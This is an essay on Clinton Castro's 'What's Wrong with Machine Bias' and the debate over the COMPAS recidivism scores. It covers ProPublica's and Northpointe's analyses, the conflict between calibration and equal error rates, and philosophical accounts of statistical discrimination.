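# Clinton Castro's "What's Wrong with Machine Bias" and the moral basis of algorithmic unfairness

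## The COMPAS dispute and the two measures of fairness

Clinton Castro's *What's Wrong with Machine Bias*, published in the journal *Ergo* in 2019, is a paper in moral philosophy about software that predicts how people will behave. Castro is an assistant professor in the Information School at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his university page lists data ethics, fair machine learning and epistemology as research interests. He begins with risk scores in the justice system and asks how such a prediction can wrong a person when the evidence supports it, given that many statistical inferences about people are permissible.

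The best-known of these scores come from COMPAS, commercial software that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists accused it of racial bias, which its maker denied. Both sides' figures were roughly right, and statisticians soon proved that a score can rarely satisfy both sides' measures of fairness at once.

### What COMPAS predicts and how courts use it

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is software from Northpointe, now Equivant. It uses more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race, to produce a score from 1 to 10 (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Washington Post, 2016). Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe intends the main score to predict a new offence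 within two years. Separate scores cover violent offences and failure to appear in court.

Courts in Broward County, Florida, use the score mainly before trial, when deciding whether to release a defendant or hold them in jail. Elsewhere, judges see the score at sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled unanimously on that practice in July 2016, in the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to stealing a car. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* quotes the court's holding that proper use of the score at sentencing does not violate due process. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that a judge may weigh the score but may not make it the sole factor behind a sentence's severity.

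Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing. The opinion describes it as an aid for placing offenders, managing them and planning their treatment. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* presentation lists "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not. Christopher Slobogin, who directs the criminal justice programme at Vanderbilt Law School, doubted that judges could keep to such limits. He told the news organisation ProPublica that a high score would, other things equal, make a minimum sentence much less likely.

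It is harder to establish whether COMPAS was still in use in 2026. New York's parole commissioners have had access to COMPAS scores, and the Vera Institute's *Toward a fairer parole process* found that they often denied parole over vague safety concerns that the scores contradicted. The New York State Senate's 2025–26 bill *AN ACT to amend the executive law and the correction law* would prohibit artificial intelligence in parole decisions. Michigan was due to start testing a new system for classifying prisoners, using technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz, on 1 December 2026. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that officials there expect predictions of violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate, though they did not explain the figure in their announcement. Prediction of this kind is clearly current, but none of these developments confirms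 that a court was still using COMPAS itself in 2026.

### ProPublica's study and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica made its accusation in a May 2016 article, "Machine Bias". *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 with a pretrial assessment. They used names and dates of birth to match these people to criminal records running to 1 April 2016. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. In a random sample of 400 cases, the matching had an error rate of 3.75 per cent.

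For the central comparison, the reporters excluded anyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people of all races. They treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
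| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted outcome, here a new arrest, whom the score had put at medium or high risk. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had received a medium or high score. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the score had put at low risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have received a low score.

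Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year samples. The error matters most for figures that depend on the proportion of recidivists in the sample. It matters less for the two error rates, because each is calculated only among recidivists or only among non-recidivists.

Northpointe responded by starting from the score instead and measuring what share of defendants with a given score reoffended. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that, among defendants with a score of seven, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, and the rates approximately matched at all ten score levels. A judge therefore does not need to know a defendant's race to interpret a score of seven. Similarly, ProPublica's own table shows that, among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants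 and 59 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest.

The agreement is looser in the low band, where the table gives 35 per cent for Black defendants and 29 per cent for white defendants. A gap like this can arise even if each score means the same for both groups, because the band combines four scores and white defendants clustered towards the lowest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the same county's data score by score and judged Northpointe's claim approximately correct.

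Critics also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands. They argued that a medium score is not a prediction that someone will reoffend, and that the line belongs above seven. ProPublica had taken its line from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. The reporters also repeated the analysis with the high band alone. Fewer people of either race then counted as false positives, but the gap ran in the same direction and the ratio between the groups grew, to 16 per cent against 5 per cent. Chouldechova likewise found a significant imbalance at the higher line. She added that such a high line is hard to reconcile with evidence that false negatives do more harm than false positives in these settings, with estimates ranging from 2.6 times as much to more than 15.

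### Three conditions on a score

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which comparison to make. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. The conditions below all concern how a score works in groups whose base rates may differ.

| Condition | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Error-rate balance | The false positive rate, and also the false negative rate |
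| Calibration | The share of people with the outcome, at each score |
| Predictive parity | The share of people with the outcome, among all those with a high-risk label |

ProPublica complained that COMPAS lacked error-rate balance. Castro calls this condition "classification parity" or "error parity", and its false-positive half "predictive equality". Northpointe based its defence on calibration and a coarser, related condition, predictive parity. The share that predictive parity compares is called the *positive predictive value* (PPV).

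Calibration and error-rate balance make different comparisons across groups, though both can sound like a demand for equal accuracy. Calibration compares what people with the same score went on to do, while error-rate balance compares the scores of people who went on to act the same way. A defendant who never reoffends has an obvious interest in error-rate balance, but a judge can use only calibration, because the judge has only the score when making the decision.

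### Why the conditions conflict

Castro's later paper *Just Machines* (2022) illustrates the conflict with an invented tool, ASTROLABE, that sorts defendants awaiting trial into low and high risk. The example is Castro's own, but the explanation broadly follows the Washington Post article. Of 300 Black defendants, ASTROLABE rates 100 as low risk, of whom 20 are arrested again, and 200 as high risk, of whom 160 are arrested again. Of 150 white defendants, it rates 100 as low risk, of whom 20 are arrested again, and 50 as high risk, of whom 40 are arrested again.

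A low label therefore means a 20 per cent chance of arrest and a high label an 80 per cent chance, whatever the defendant's race, so ASTROLABE is calibrated. Among defendants with no new arrest, 40 of the 120 Black defendants had a high label, a false positive rate of one in three. The rate for white defendants was one in nine, or 10 of 90.

In the manuscript, Castro incorrectly gives these last figures as 2/15 and 1/15 and concludes that Black defendants with no new arrest are twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a mistaken high label. But 2/15 is 40 out of all 300 Black defendants, and 1/15 is 10 out of all 150 white defendants. These are shares of each whole group, not false positive rates. The correct ratio is three to one, so the error understates the disparity the example is meant to show.

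The gap follows from the base rates, which are 60 per cent for the Black defendants and 40 per cent for the white. If a low label always means a 20 per cent rate of new arrests and a high label always means 80 per cent, two thirds of the Black defendants and one third of the white defendants must be labelled high risk to produce those base rates. One in five people labelled high risk is not arrested again, so a larger proportion of the Black defendants are wrongly given that label. A smaller proportion of the Black defendants have no new arrest, which further raises the error rate among those who don't.

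Chouldechova put the relation in a single equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories. In a given group, a share p × (1 − FNR) of the members are correctly labeled high-risk. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV members are mistakenly labeled high-risk. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the whole group that is mistakenly labeled high-risk, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share among members without the outcome.

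For ASTROLABE's Black defendants, p is 0.6, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 20/180, or one ninth. The three factors are 1.5, 0.25 and 8/9, so their product is one third. For the white defendants, p is 0.4, PPV is again 0.8 and FNR is 20/60, or one third. The factors are 2/3, 0.25 and 2/3, so their product is one ninth.

The equation also shows what equalizing the false positive rates would require if PPV stayed at 0.8 for both groups. The white rate could not rise to the Black rate of one third, because even if ASTROLABE flagged every white defendant who was going to have a new arrest, the white rate would reach only one sixth. The Black rate could fall to the white rate of one ninth, but the tool would then have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who go on to a new arrest, making its false negative rate for Black defendants more than twice its rate for white defendants.

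In the Broward data, the base rate of reoffending is 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differ, COMPAS must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both for the two groups at any threshold where it satisfies predictive parity.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a cutoff. Their calibration condition is stricter than Chouldechova's because it requires, for example, that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 in each group have the outcome. Instead of comparing error rates, they require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. A score can meet all these conditions only if prediction is perfect, meaning the data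 leave no doubt about anyone, or if the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, the simplest solution is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for telling people apart. A score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the data come close to one of these two cases. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a human judge who estimates risk as much as to software.

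The same exceptions follow from Chouldechova's equation. If the base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups, so the groups can have both equal PPVs and equal error rates. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1, so the middle factor is zero and there are no false positives.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the decisions based on risk scores. Suppose that detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime brings a benefit of 1, and that every detention subtracts a fixed amount *c* between 0 and 1. The expected gain from detaining a person is their risk minus *c*, so the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds *c*, whatever their race. If false positive rates must also be equal across races, the best policy uses a different threshold for each race. A court might detain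 white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Of two defendants who score 5, one white and one Black, only the white defendant would be detained. A single threshold would treat them alike, but Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime would be jailed more often than white defendants who would not. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that equalizing false positive rates substantially reduced public safety, while using a single threshold produced stark racial disparities.

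## Castro's puzzle: how a well-supported prediction can wrong someone

"What's Wrong with Machine Bias" (2019) is about software that informs decisions about bail, parole and prison sentences. Castro holds that these tools are biased against historically marginalized groups even though their judgments are *well-evidenced*, meaning that the available data support them, whether or not they prove true of a particular person. Past wrongful discrimination has left patterns in the data, and tools trained on the data reproduce them.

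### Three claims that are hard to hold together

The puzzle has three parts:

1. The tools' judgments wrong members of marginalized groups.
2. Those judgments are well-evidenced.
3. Well-evidenced statistical inferences about people are often permissible.

The three claims are consistent, because "often" allows exceptions, but it is hard to explain why these judgments are exceptions. Anyone who blames poor evidence gives up the second claim, and anyone who blames statistics as such gives up the third. Castro wants to explain the wrong while keeping both claims.

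Suppose a clinic invites everyone over 50 to take a bowel cancer test, because the disease is more common from that age. Most of the people invited are healthy, and the clinic has judged each of them by the statistics of a group. Hardly anyone would say it has wronged them. If the fault in COMPAS were simply that it applies group statistics to individuals, the clinic would be at fault too.

A difference between groups does not seem to be enough either. Men reoffend more often than women, so risk tools predict reoffending for more of them. Davies and Douglas (2020) cite Castro's paper when they make this observation in *Learning to Discriminate*, and they add that the disproportion is not obviously bad.

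### Why better evidence would not remove the problem

Many tools can fairly be criticised for relying on poor evidence. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime. A tool trained on the arrest records may then predict arrests well but crimes badly. But Davies and Douglas point out that past discrimination can also raise the true rate of offending among its victims, in which case even accurate records will show a difference between groups.

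Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, a master's thesis at Tampere University, describes this second kind of case. The data correctly record an existing inequality, the predictions are reasonably accurate, and officials act on them without prejudice for a legitimate purpose such as preventing crime. The officials can tell their critics that they mean nothing personal, since they did not create the inequality and cannot control it. Sahlgren still thinks there must be a moral case against them, which is close to Castro's starting point.

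Sahlgren then considers whether statistical evidence is defective in itself. DNA evidence is statistical, because its strength depends on how common a genetic profile is in a population, yet American courts have convicted people on DNA evidence alone. Even testimony carries weight only because of a generalization about how reliable witnesses are.

Some critics require evidence to have a causal link to what it is evidence of. Sahlgren first replies that police may rely on a motive, which helps to explain a crime, or on a bloodstain, which the crime explains. They may also rely on evidence that only shares a common cause with the crime. In Sahlgren's example, a philosopher called Mary tells her colleague Matt that she has given up Plato for Aristotle. She describes the confrontation in her diary, and Matt kills her. Her confession led to both the diary entry and the killing. Neither caused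 the other, but the police may still use the diary as evidence. A correlation between race and crime may likewise have common causes, such as poverty and past oppression.

The diary example is less decisive than it first appears, because Mary's entry records something that happened between her and this particular suspect, while a group's rate of reoffending would be practically the same whatever any one defendant had done or was going to do. But the clinic's figures for people over 50 also hardly depend on any one person, so this difference cannot by itself make an inference morally wrong.

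### Castro's answer: a risk of error that a person could reasonably reject

Castro's own answer is that an agent fails to respect a person's individuality if the agent treats them in a way that risks misclassifying them, and they could reasonably reject that risk. This paraphrases the principle as quoted in *People are not coins* (2022).

The idea of reasonable rejection is familiar from T. M. Scanlon's moral philosophy. Roughly, one compares the burden a practice puts on a person with the burdens others would bear if the practice stopped. The person's complaint is reasonable if their burden is harder to justify.

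The principle applies to how people are treated, so a court can have good evidence for its belief about a defendant and still do wrong by acting on it. A score of seven may correctly indicate a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, but a court that jails everyone with that score will jail many people who would not have reoffended. The principle also covers everyone exposed to that risk, including people the tool classifies correctly. It states one way of failing to respect individuality, without ruling out others.

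It easily distinguishes the clinic from the court. A healthy 55-year-old invited for screening faces a minor inconvenience and perhaps a false alarm, but gets some protection against a serious disease and can decline. A defendant cannot decline to be scored, may spend months in jail because of a mistake, and gets little of the benefit, which goes mainly to other people. The defendant therefore has far stronger grounds for objecting, even though the two practices may rest on equally good statistics.

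So far, though, this is a complaint that a white defendant could make as well. To explain why COMPAS wrongs Black defendants in particular, their risk has to be larger or harder to justify. Whether it is larger depends on how one measures it. ASTROLABE, the invented tool from Castro's later paper, gives four different comparisons:

| Risk of error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
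| Any wrong label, among all defendants | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| A mistaken high label, among all defendants | 2 in 15 | 1 in 15 |
| A mistaken high label, among those with no new arrest | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 |
| A mistaken high label, among those with a high label | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

The overall risk of a wrong label is equal because more of ASTROLABE's mistakes about white defendants are in their favour. This equality is little comfort to a Black defendant, since a mistaken low label doesn't harm the person who receives it. The second and third rows include only harmful mistakes, and the risk of these is two or three times as great for Black defendants. In the last row, which takes the label as known, the risk is equal again.

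A defendant can cite the third row and a prosecutor the fourth. Castro's principle, as worded, does not specify which row to use, because the size of a risk depends on which facts one takes as given.

Comparing men and women raises a further difficulty. If men reoffend more often, a calibrated tool will tend to give them more mistaken high-risk labels too, for the same arithmetical reason. Either men can also reasonably reject the risk, or something besides the gap in error rates matters in the case of Black defendants. The obvious candidate is the discrimination behind the data. A person might reasonably refuse to carry a greater risk of jail because others have already wronged their group. With that addition, the principle separates COMPAS from the clinic and from the case of men, but a good part of the explanation then comes from the history and not from the risk of error.

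*People are not coins* takes a more sweeping view of individuality, on which predictions from the probabilities of human groups inevitably violate people's right to be treated as individuals. Equality between groups then serves to spread the resulting harms and benefits proportionally. Castro's principle is more lenient because it rules out only risks that someone could reasonably reject. It therefore leaves some inferences permissible, which preserves the third claim of the puzzle.

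### Eidelson on treating people as individuals

Castro's appeal to individuality belongs to an older discussion. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that respect for individuality requires *recognition respect*, which means giving proper weight to a morally important property that persons have. Eidelson explains this property in terms of autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. Respecting individuality in this sense does not require anyone to give up generalizing. Eidelson therefore argues that the wrong cannot be quite what people usually seem to mean when they complain of not being treated as individuals, which is that others have judged them as members of a group. The later article *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* describes the duty more concretely, as taking due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal.

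Sahlgren sets out two conditions from Eidelson's work. The Character Condition requires decision-makers to consider reasonably available information about how a person has exercised their autonomy. The Agency Condition requires them not to judge people's choices in a way that belittles their capacity to choose. A statistic about a group is genuine information about its members, so decision-makers don't need to ignore it, but respect requires them to consider more information about the individual as well.

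Sahlgren illustrates the worry about automated decisions with an example from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. A driver breaks the speed limit on the way to a hospital. An automated system may only record the offence, whereas a human official could learn about the emergency and excuse it. An automated system might also deny somebody a loan because of a correlation with their brand of smartphone.

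Applied to COMPAS, Eidelson's conditions mostly concern how a court uses the score. Several of the inputs, especially criminal history, reflect the defendant's choices. A judge could meet the Character Condition by also considering the circumstances of those choices and what the defendant has done since, but probably not by relying only on the score. This fits the Wisconsin court's rule that the score may not be the sole factor behind a sentence's severity.

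The Character Condition does not explain the complaint about unequal errors, however. A tool might take account of every available fact about how each defendant has lived. If the groups' base rates still differed and prediction remained imperfect, a calibrated version could produce more false positives among Black defendants. Those defendants might have a complaint under Castro's principle, but they would not have one under the Character Condition.

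Sahlgren, who draws on Eidelson's wider theory of discrimination, therefore locates the wrong instead in the harm algorithmic discrimination does, the demeaning message it conveys, and the disrespectful conduct it encourages by reinforcing stigma. He accepts the awkward consequence that secret discrimination may be morally neutral in some limited cases, because a system nobody knows about conveys no message. He responds that transparency is a precondition for other principles, such as accountability and trust. Many readers will feel that someone kept in jail by such a system has a complaint even while the discrimination remains secret.

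In criminal law, Eidelson's account can also support a stricter rule, that the state may punish people only for their own actions. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a forecast breaks this rule, even if the forecast is accurate. The rule protects defendants of every race equally, so it cannot explain a wrong that falls only on some groups. It is also less useful before trial, when Broward County mainly uses COMPAS, because American law does not class pretrial detention as punishment.

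### Jorgensen on predictors that people can foresee and avoid

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen holds that the state may use statistical prediction only if citizens can anticipate which variables it will use and avoid them by acting intentionally. On this view, the state may not treat unchosen properties as evidence that someone has broken the law. The same applies to indexes of distributive injustice, which are traits that mainly show who has received less than a fair share.

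This gives a clear reason for treating the court differently from the clinic. The clinic uses an unchosen property, age, but it is not looking for evidence of crime. COMPAS uses age and sex to help predict offending, and defendants cannot avoid either through their actions. Past convictions are easier to defend as inputs, since people can usually avoid them by obeying the law, though heavy policing makes this harder in some neighbourhoods. The number of inputs is also a problem, because few people could anticipate more than 100 factors and arrange their lives accordingly.

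Davies and Douglas see nothing obviously bad in the higher predictions for men, but Jorgensen's stricter requirement rules out sex as a predictor of crime because nobody chooses their sex. Excluding it may disadvantage women, because a tool that leaves out sex will overstate their risk if they reoffend less often than men with the same record.

The view also addresses a different fault from the one ProPublica found. A tool could use only a few well-publicized, avoidable inputs and still have unequal false positive rates, while a tool with equal rates could depend on traits that nobody chose.

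### Davies and Douglas on inputs that stand in for race

COMPAS does not take race as an input, but Davies and Douglas doubt that this rules out the most direct form of racial discrimination. If race correlates with recorded reoffending, a machine-learning tool with enough data will probably find a combination of other variables that carries the same information. They call this combination a *perfect proxy* when it captures the correlation completely, so that adding race to the inputs would not change anyone's risk classification. Traditional tools also contain proxies for race, but usually imperfect ones.

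It is debatable whether using a perfect proxy for race counts as treating people worse because of their race. On one reading, it counts only if the concept of race plays a part in the process that leads to the treatment. On another, it is enough that race itself causes the characteristics the tool picks out. Davies and Douglas set this question aside and compare the moral wrong in using race explicitly, using a perfect proxy, and using an imperfect one.

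Their results depend on why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong to treat people worse for things beyond their control, then all three practices are usually unfair, since most tools use factors such as age or a parent's offending, and there is no general reason to rank one practice below another. If we instead follow the philosopher Laurence Thomas, the wrong is using an unjustifiably coarse predictor when finer ones are available. Machine learning is then less objectionable than older tools, because it can make finer distinctions. This notion of individuality is more modest than Castro's, and a sufficiently detailed tool could satisfy it even if its mistakes fell mainly on one group.

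The outcomes of discrimination give a more promising explanation. Davies and Douglas imagine a racial group whose members have stronger incentives to commit crime because of systematic oppression, and so offend at higher rates. An accurate tool therefore places more of them in the high-risk category, and courts give them harsher sentences. These sentences make the earlier oppression more harmful, and so aggravate the injustice.

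This explanation seems to handle all three claims of Castro's puzzle. The evidence is sound, and the wrong comes from adding a penalty to an existing injustice. The clinic adds no such penalty, and if past mistreatment had made a disease more common in some group, inviting its members to take a useful test would help repair the damage. The higher predictions for men are also less troubling, unless a similar history lies behind them. But the explanation leaves out the defendant's complaint about error, because harsh sentences would aggravate the injustice even if every prediction came true.

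Davies and Douglas conclude that on some accounts using a perfect proxy for race is more wrong than using an imperfect one, and that on some it is plausibly as wrong as explicit racial profiling. Determining whether a particular tool contains a perfect proxy requires examining its data. Unequal error rates are not enough to establish this, because different base rates can produce them even when the inputs carry only part of the information in race.

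### How other writers have used the paper

Most citations of Castro's paper have been brief. Davies and Douglas cite it for the point about men, and *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) lists it in its references, though *People are not coins* reproduces its central principle. Castro returned to related questions with Rubel and Pham in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, which discusses criminal sentencing in terms of autonomy and agency.

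In a footnote to their manuscript of *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, Purves and Davis (2023) cite Castro, along with Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, for the more specific view that a violation of error-rate balance is evidence of unfairness but a violation of calibration is not.

The first half of this fits Castro's principle well. A false positive is a misclassification, so a high false positive rate is evidence of a risk that someone might reasonably reject. But the rates are only evidence. A small gap between groups might give nobody a reasonable complaint when little is at stake, and a tool that jailed innocent people of every race at the same high rate would give everybody a reasonable complaint even with no gap between groups.

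The second half does not follow from the principle. Suppose that 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended, but only 40 per cent of Black defendants with that score did. A court that detained everyone with a seven would mistakenly detain 60 per cent of the Black defendants with that score and 40 per cent of the white ones. The score would be miscalibrated, and Black defendants could object to the kind of risk that Castro describes. Setting calibration aside requires a further argument, such as Hellman's, which relies on the difference between belief and action.

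Purves and Davis assume that unequal error rates are unfair and consider two remedies that use a defendant's race. A court could set a different threshold for each race, as in the policy that Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied. Or a tool could have separate "tracks" that weight the same facts differently by race. In their example, each drug conviction adds two points to a white defendant's score and one point to a Black defendant's, because police target Black Americans disproportionately for drug arrests. A white defendant and a Black defendant each have two such convictions and six points from other factors. The white defendant scores ten, which is the threshold for high risk, and the Black defendant scores eight.

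The remedies look alike from that white defendant's position, but Purves and Davis find a difference in what people can expect beforehand. Separate thresholds put all white defendants at a comparative disadvantage before anyone knows their individual scores. Separate tracks can in principle benefit both groups if they predict more accurately for each, although some individuals in both will do worse. That difference could matter a good deal on Castro's principle, because a person has less reason to reject a risk if the practice that imposes it also makes a mistake about them less likely.

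## Whether calibration or equal error rates can settle what is fair

When base rates differ, a court usually cannot have both calibration and error-rate balance, so it matters whether fairness requires either one. Some philosophers defend calibration, others defend equal error rates, and Castro's *Just Machines* rejects both. Much of the argument is about whether a measure is *necessary* for fairness (any tool that fails it is unfair) or *sufficient* (any tool that meets it is fair), and a single good counterexample refutes either claim.

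### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) describes a clearly fair predictor and works out which fairness criteria it violates. People receive coins at random and are randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other predictor could be expected to do better.

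Room A holds twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose that the coins with each label land heads in exactly the proportion on the label, and that heads is the positive outcome.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
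| False negative rate | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| Correct, among predictions of heads | 3 in 4 | 3 in 5 |
| Wrong predictions overall | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |

The predictor does worse in room B only because the coins there are closer to even. It satisfies calibration but violates the other ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers. The impossibility results do not explain these failures, because the base rates are equal. The example gives Northpointe limited support, since predictive parity, which was part of its defence, is among the ten measures violated.

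Calibration was certain to be satisfied in Hedden's coin example, because the labels are accurate and the scores match them, so Hedden gives a separate argument for it. If the same score meant a higher chance of heads in one room than in the other, anyone using the score would need to know the room to know what to believe, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden presents calibration as a plausible necessary condition for fairness but doubts that it is sufficient.

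*People are not coins* objects that a label describes one particular coin, whereas a COMPAS score depends on what other people with similar records went on to do. Predicting someone's behaviour from other people's may call for protections that would be pointless for coins. Hedden grants that the rooms are unrealistic, since they have no history of oppression and no influence on the coins, but he extends the case to people. If the people scored by any calibrated predictor of reoffending were divided at random between two rooms, the error rates might well differ, yet the predictor wouldn't be unfair to anyone because of their room.

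This extension answers the complaint about using other people's data, but not someone who demands equal error rates only between groups that society has treated unequally, because the people in a room are not such a group.

Hedden also separates predictions from the decisions people base on them. A city worried about how a congestion charge affects poorer drivers can keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax. Likewise, a court might keep a fair predictor and change its thresholds, or a government might address the background inequality. Where such remedies are unavailable, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to alter or abandon even a fair predictor.

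### Long's case against equal false positive rates

For Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to its mistakes, and the weighting appears in the threshold for action. Let TP and FP be the values of correctly and mistakenly detaining someone, and TN and FN the values of correctly and mistakenly releasing them. On a simple expected-value approach, a court should detain a person when their risk exceeds

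(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

If a mistaken detention does three times as much harm as a mistaken release, the threshold for detention is three quarters, whatever the group's base rate. Long accepts that groups may need different thresholds if mistakes harm one of them more, and sees many reasons to think that detention is worse for Black defendants. But equalizing false positive rates would require different thresholds merely because the base rates differ.

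Long illustrates the point with a teacher who grades essays A or B. In section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them by mistake, and 20 in section 2, four of them by mistake. A B is therefore correct 80 per cent of the time in both sections. But 10 per cent of the essays that deserve an A get a B in section 1, compared with 40 per cent in section 2.

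Filbert, who deserved an A in section 2 but got a B, complains that being in his section made this mistake four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B had the same 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and so has no complaint of unfairness towards his section. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving twelve Bs of which three were mistakes, its false positive rate would have been 15 per cent, still far below section 2's 40 per cent. But Filbert would then have had reason to prefer section 2, because a B in section 1 would have had a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

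Long's example is less clear-cut than it looks. The grades are not fully calibrated, since an A is correct 90 per cent of the time in section 1 but only 60 per cent in section 2. Filbert can also insist, as a defendant with no new arrest can, on counting mistakes among the people who deserved better, which again gives 10 and 40 per cent.

Even so, Long's conclusion about Filbert is probably right. If the teacher ignores sections, the gap must come from the essays, because more of the A essays in section 2 are near the border. Filbert's essay would be just as near the border in section 1. Race differs from a class section because a Black defendant might have had fewer arrests for the same conduct, and so a lower score, if they had been white. That defendant, unlike Filbert, has a reason to prefer the other group, although Long could fairly say that the complaint is about policing, not the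 false positive rate itself.

Long traces the appeal of equal error rates to cases without uncertainty. If an organizer knows that 150 people are short enough for a caving trip but can take only 120, men and women should face the same one-in-five chance of being left out. A court, however, does not know which defendants are harmless.

In Long's other main example, a court gives cash to everyone scored as being at high risk of rearrest. Among defendants who would not be rearrested, a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants would receive the money, and equalizing the false positive rates would mean requiring a higher score from Black defendants. Long concludes that equalizing these rates favours leniency towards Black defendants in the COMPAS case only by coincidence, because the disadvantaged group also has the higher base rate.

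### What a calibrated score means

Defenders of calibration often say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whatever a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, people with a score of 8 fall into eight groups of equal size by race, age and sex. The outcome occurs for 80 per cent of people in each racial group, Black and white, and in each age group, but for 92.5 per cent of the men and 67.5 per cent of the women.

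One of these people is Emily, a white woman of 20. Her risk appears to be 80 per cent based on her race, 67.5 per cent based on her sex, and 70 per cent based on her race, sex and age together. Calibration by race does not settle which figure is hers. This is the *reference class problem*, the old difficulty of deciding which group's statistics apply to an individual.

Calibrating for more groups would help with accuracy, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong could always be defined as a group. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that person's risk directly and would not need calibration.

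The argument refutes the claim that calibration guarantees fairness to individuals. Calibration still provides a weaker guarantee, that a court reading scores at face value will not, on average, overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to the person being scored, though it should still matter to a county deciding whether to adopt a tool. The argument does not favour equal error rates either, because Hu finds the same problem in every group measure meant to show how fairly an individual has been treated.

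Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a comparison with hiring to object to calibration, and suggests that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness. Suppose all applicants for a sales job take the same test, and women who score 7 later sell less than men who score 7 because some customers prefer to buy from men. To calibrate the scores, the employer would have to lower women's scores because they are women, which many people would consider the unfair policy.

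Hedden discusses a similar conflict between calibration and blindness to groups. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that those in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and those in room B a 0.3 chance, a calibrated predictor would have to take the room into account. Hedden would give up blindness rather than calibration. That choice is easier to accept when the predictions are about coins in rooms than when they are about saleswomen.

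### Error rates as evidence and as a requirement

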